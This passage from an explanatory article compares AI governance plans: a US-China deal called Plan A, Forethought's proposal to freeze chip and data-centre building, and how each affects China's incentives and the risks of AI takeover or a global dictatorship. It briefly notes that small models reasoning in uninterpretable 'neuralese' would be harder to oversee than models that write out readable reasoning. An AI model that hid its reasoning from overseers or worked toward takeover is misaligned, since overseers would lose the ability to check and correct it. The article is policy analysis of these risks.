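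China would gain from the deal even if both countries destroyed their new chips. It would still have years of published methods, and Davidson thinks it would probably have caught up in chip technology too. He considers it very plausible that China's industrial strength would then make it dominant, and fears that this would lead to a single global dictator. But he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

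Kokotajlo wants several countries to have frontier AI. He told Lawfare that if all the leading companies were in one country, its government could nationalise them, and one person might then control every powerful AI. He also thinks China and Russia have reason to fear that an American superintelligence would undermine their governments. Near parity is therefore part of both the plan's purpose and China's reason to join.

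However, China may not think it is losing the race. The AI Futures Project's critic notes that China already leads in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. The critic doubts that a rising power would accept such an invasive deal to prevent a defeat it didn't expect. An author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but thought it would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

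### Freezing hardware instead

Forethought's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Without a growing stock of chips, the race would be slower if the agreement broke down, and neither country would have to destroy much of its economy to prevent a race.

Davidson acknowledges two serious drawbacks of better software compared with more compute. First, it might produce smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't easily interpret, whereas more compute allows developers to use very large models that write out their reasoning in readable words. Second, new methods would leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. He suggests improving security and favouring methods that work only with a great deal of compute or on special hardware.

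Plan A favors adding chips and holding back software, provided that the new chips can be destroyed. But its authors' replies to readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement show that they consider the question open. One reader proposed restricting the chip supply while software continued to improve, which the reader thought could often buy 15 to 30 years. A reply described this as one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Another reply said that dismantling the chip industry altogether might be as good as Plan A or better, though hidden projects would be more of a threat.

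Much depends on whether governments can better control software or hardware. The reader who wanted to dismantle the industry doubted that regulators could slow software progress by more than half. This reader expected companies to present new methods as harmless improvements, and thought that by the time officials in different countries agreed that one was dangerous, everyone would be using it. The reader trusted governments to control chips and factories more competently because they are physical objects.

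Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but argues for freezing hardware first because that keeps more options open. Countries could allow more chips later if software turned out to be too dangerous, but they would be reluctant to destroy chips they had already built.

Software progress is also hard to reverse, which weakens this argument. Countries could stop developing new methods but couldn't unlearn existing ones. If they later allowed more chips, any restart would combine those chips with the better methods. A freeze would preserve the option of adding chips safely only if it also kept the most dangerous methods from spreading.

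China would also have less reason to accept a hardware freeze than Plan A. A freeze at today's ratio would leave the United States with about seven times China's computing power and stop China from catching up by making its own chips. If the agreement failed, the United States would keep most of its ability to win a race.
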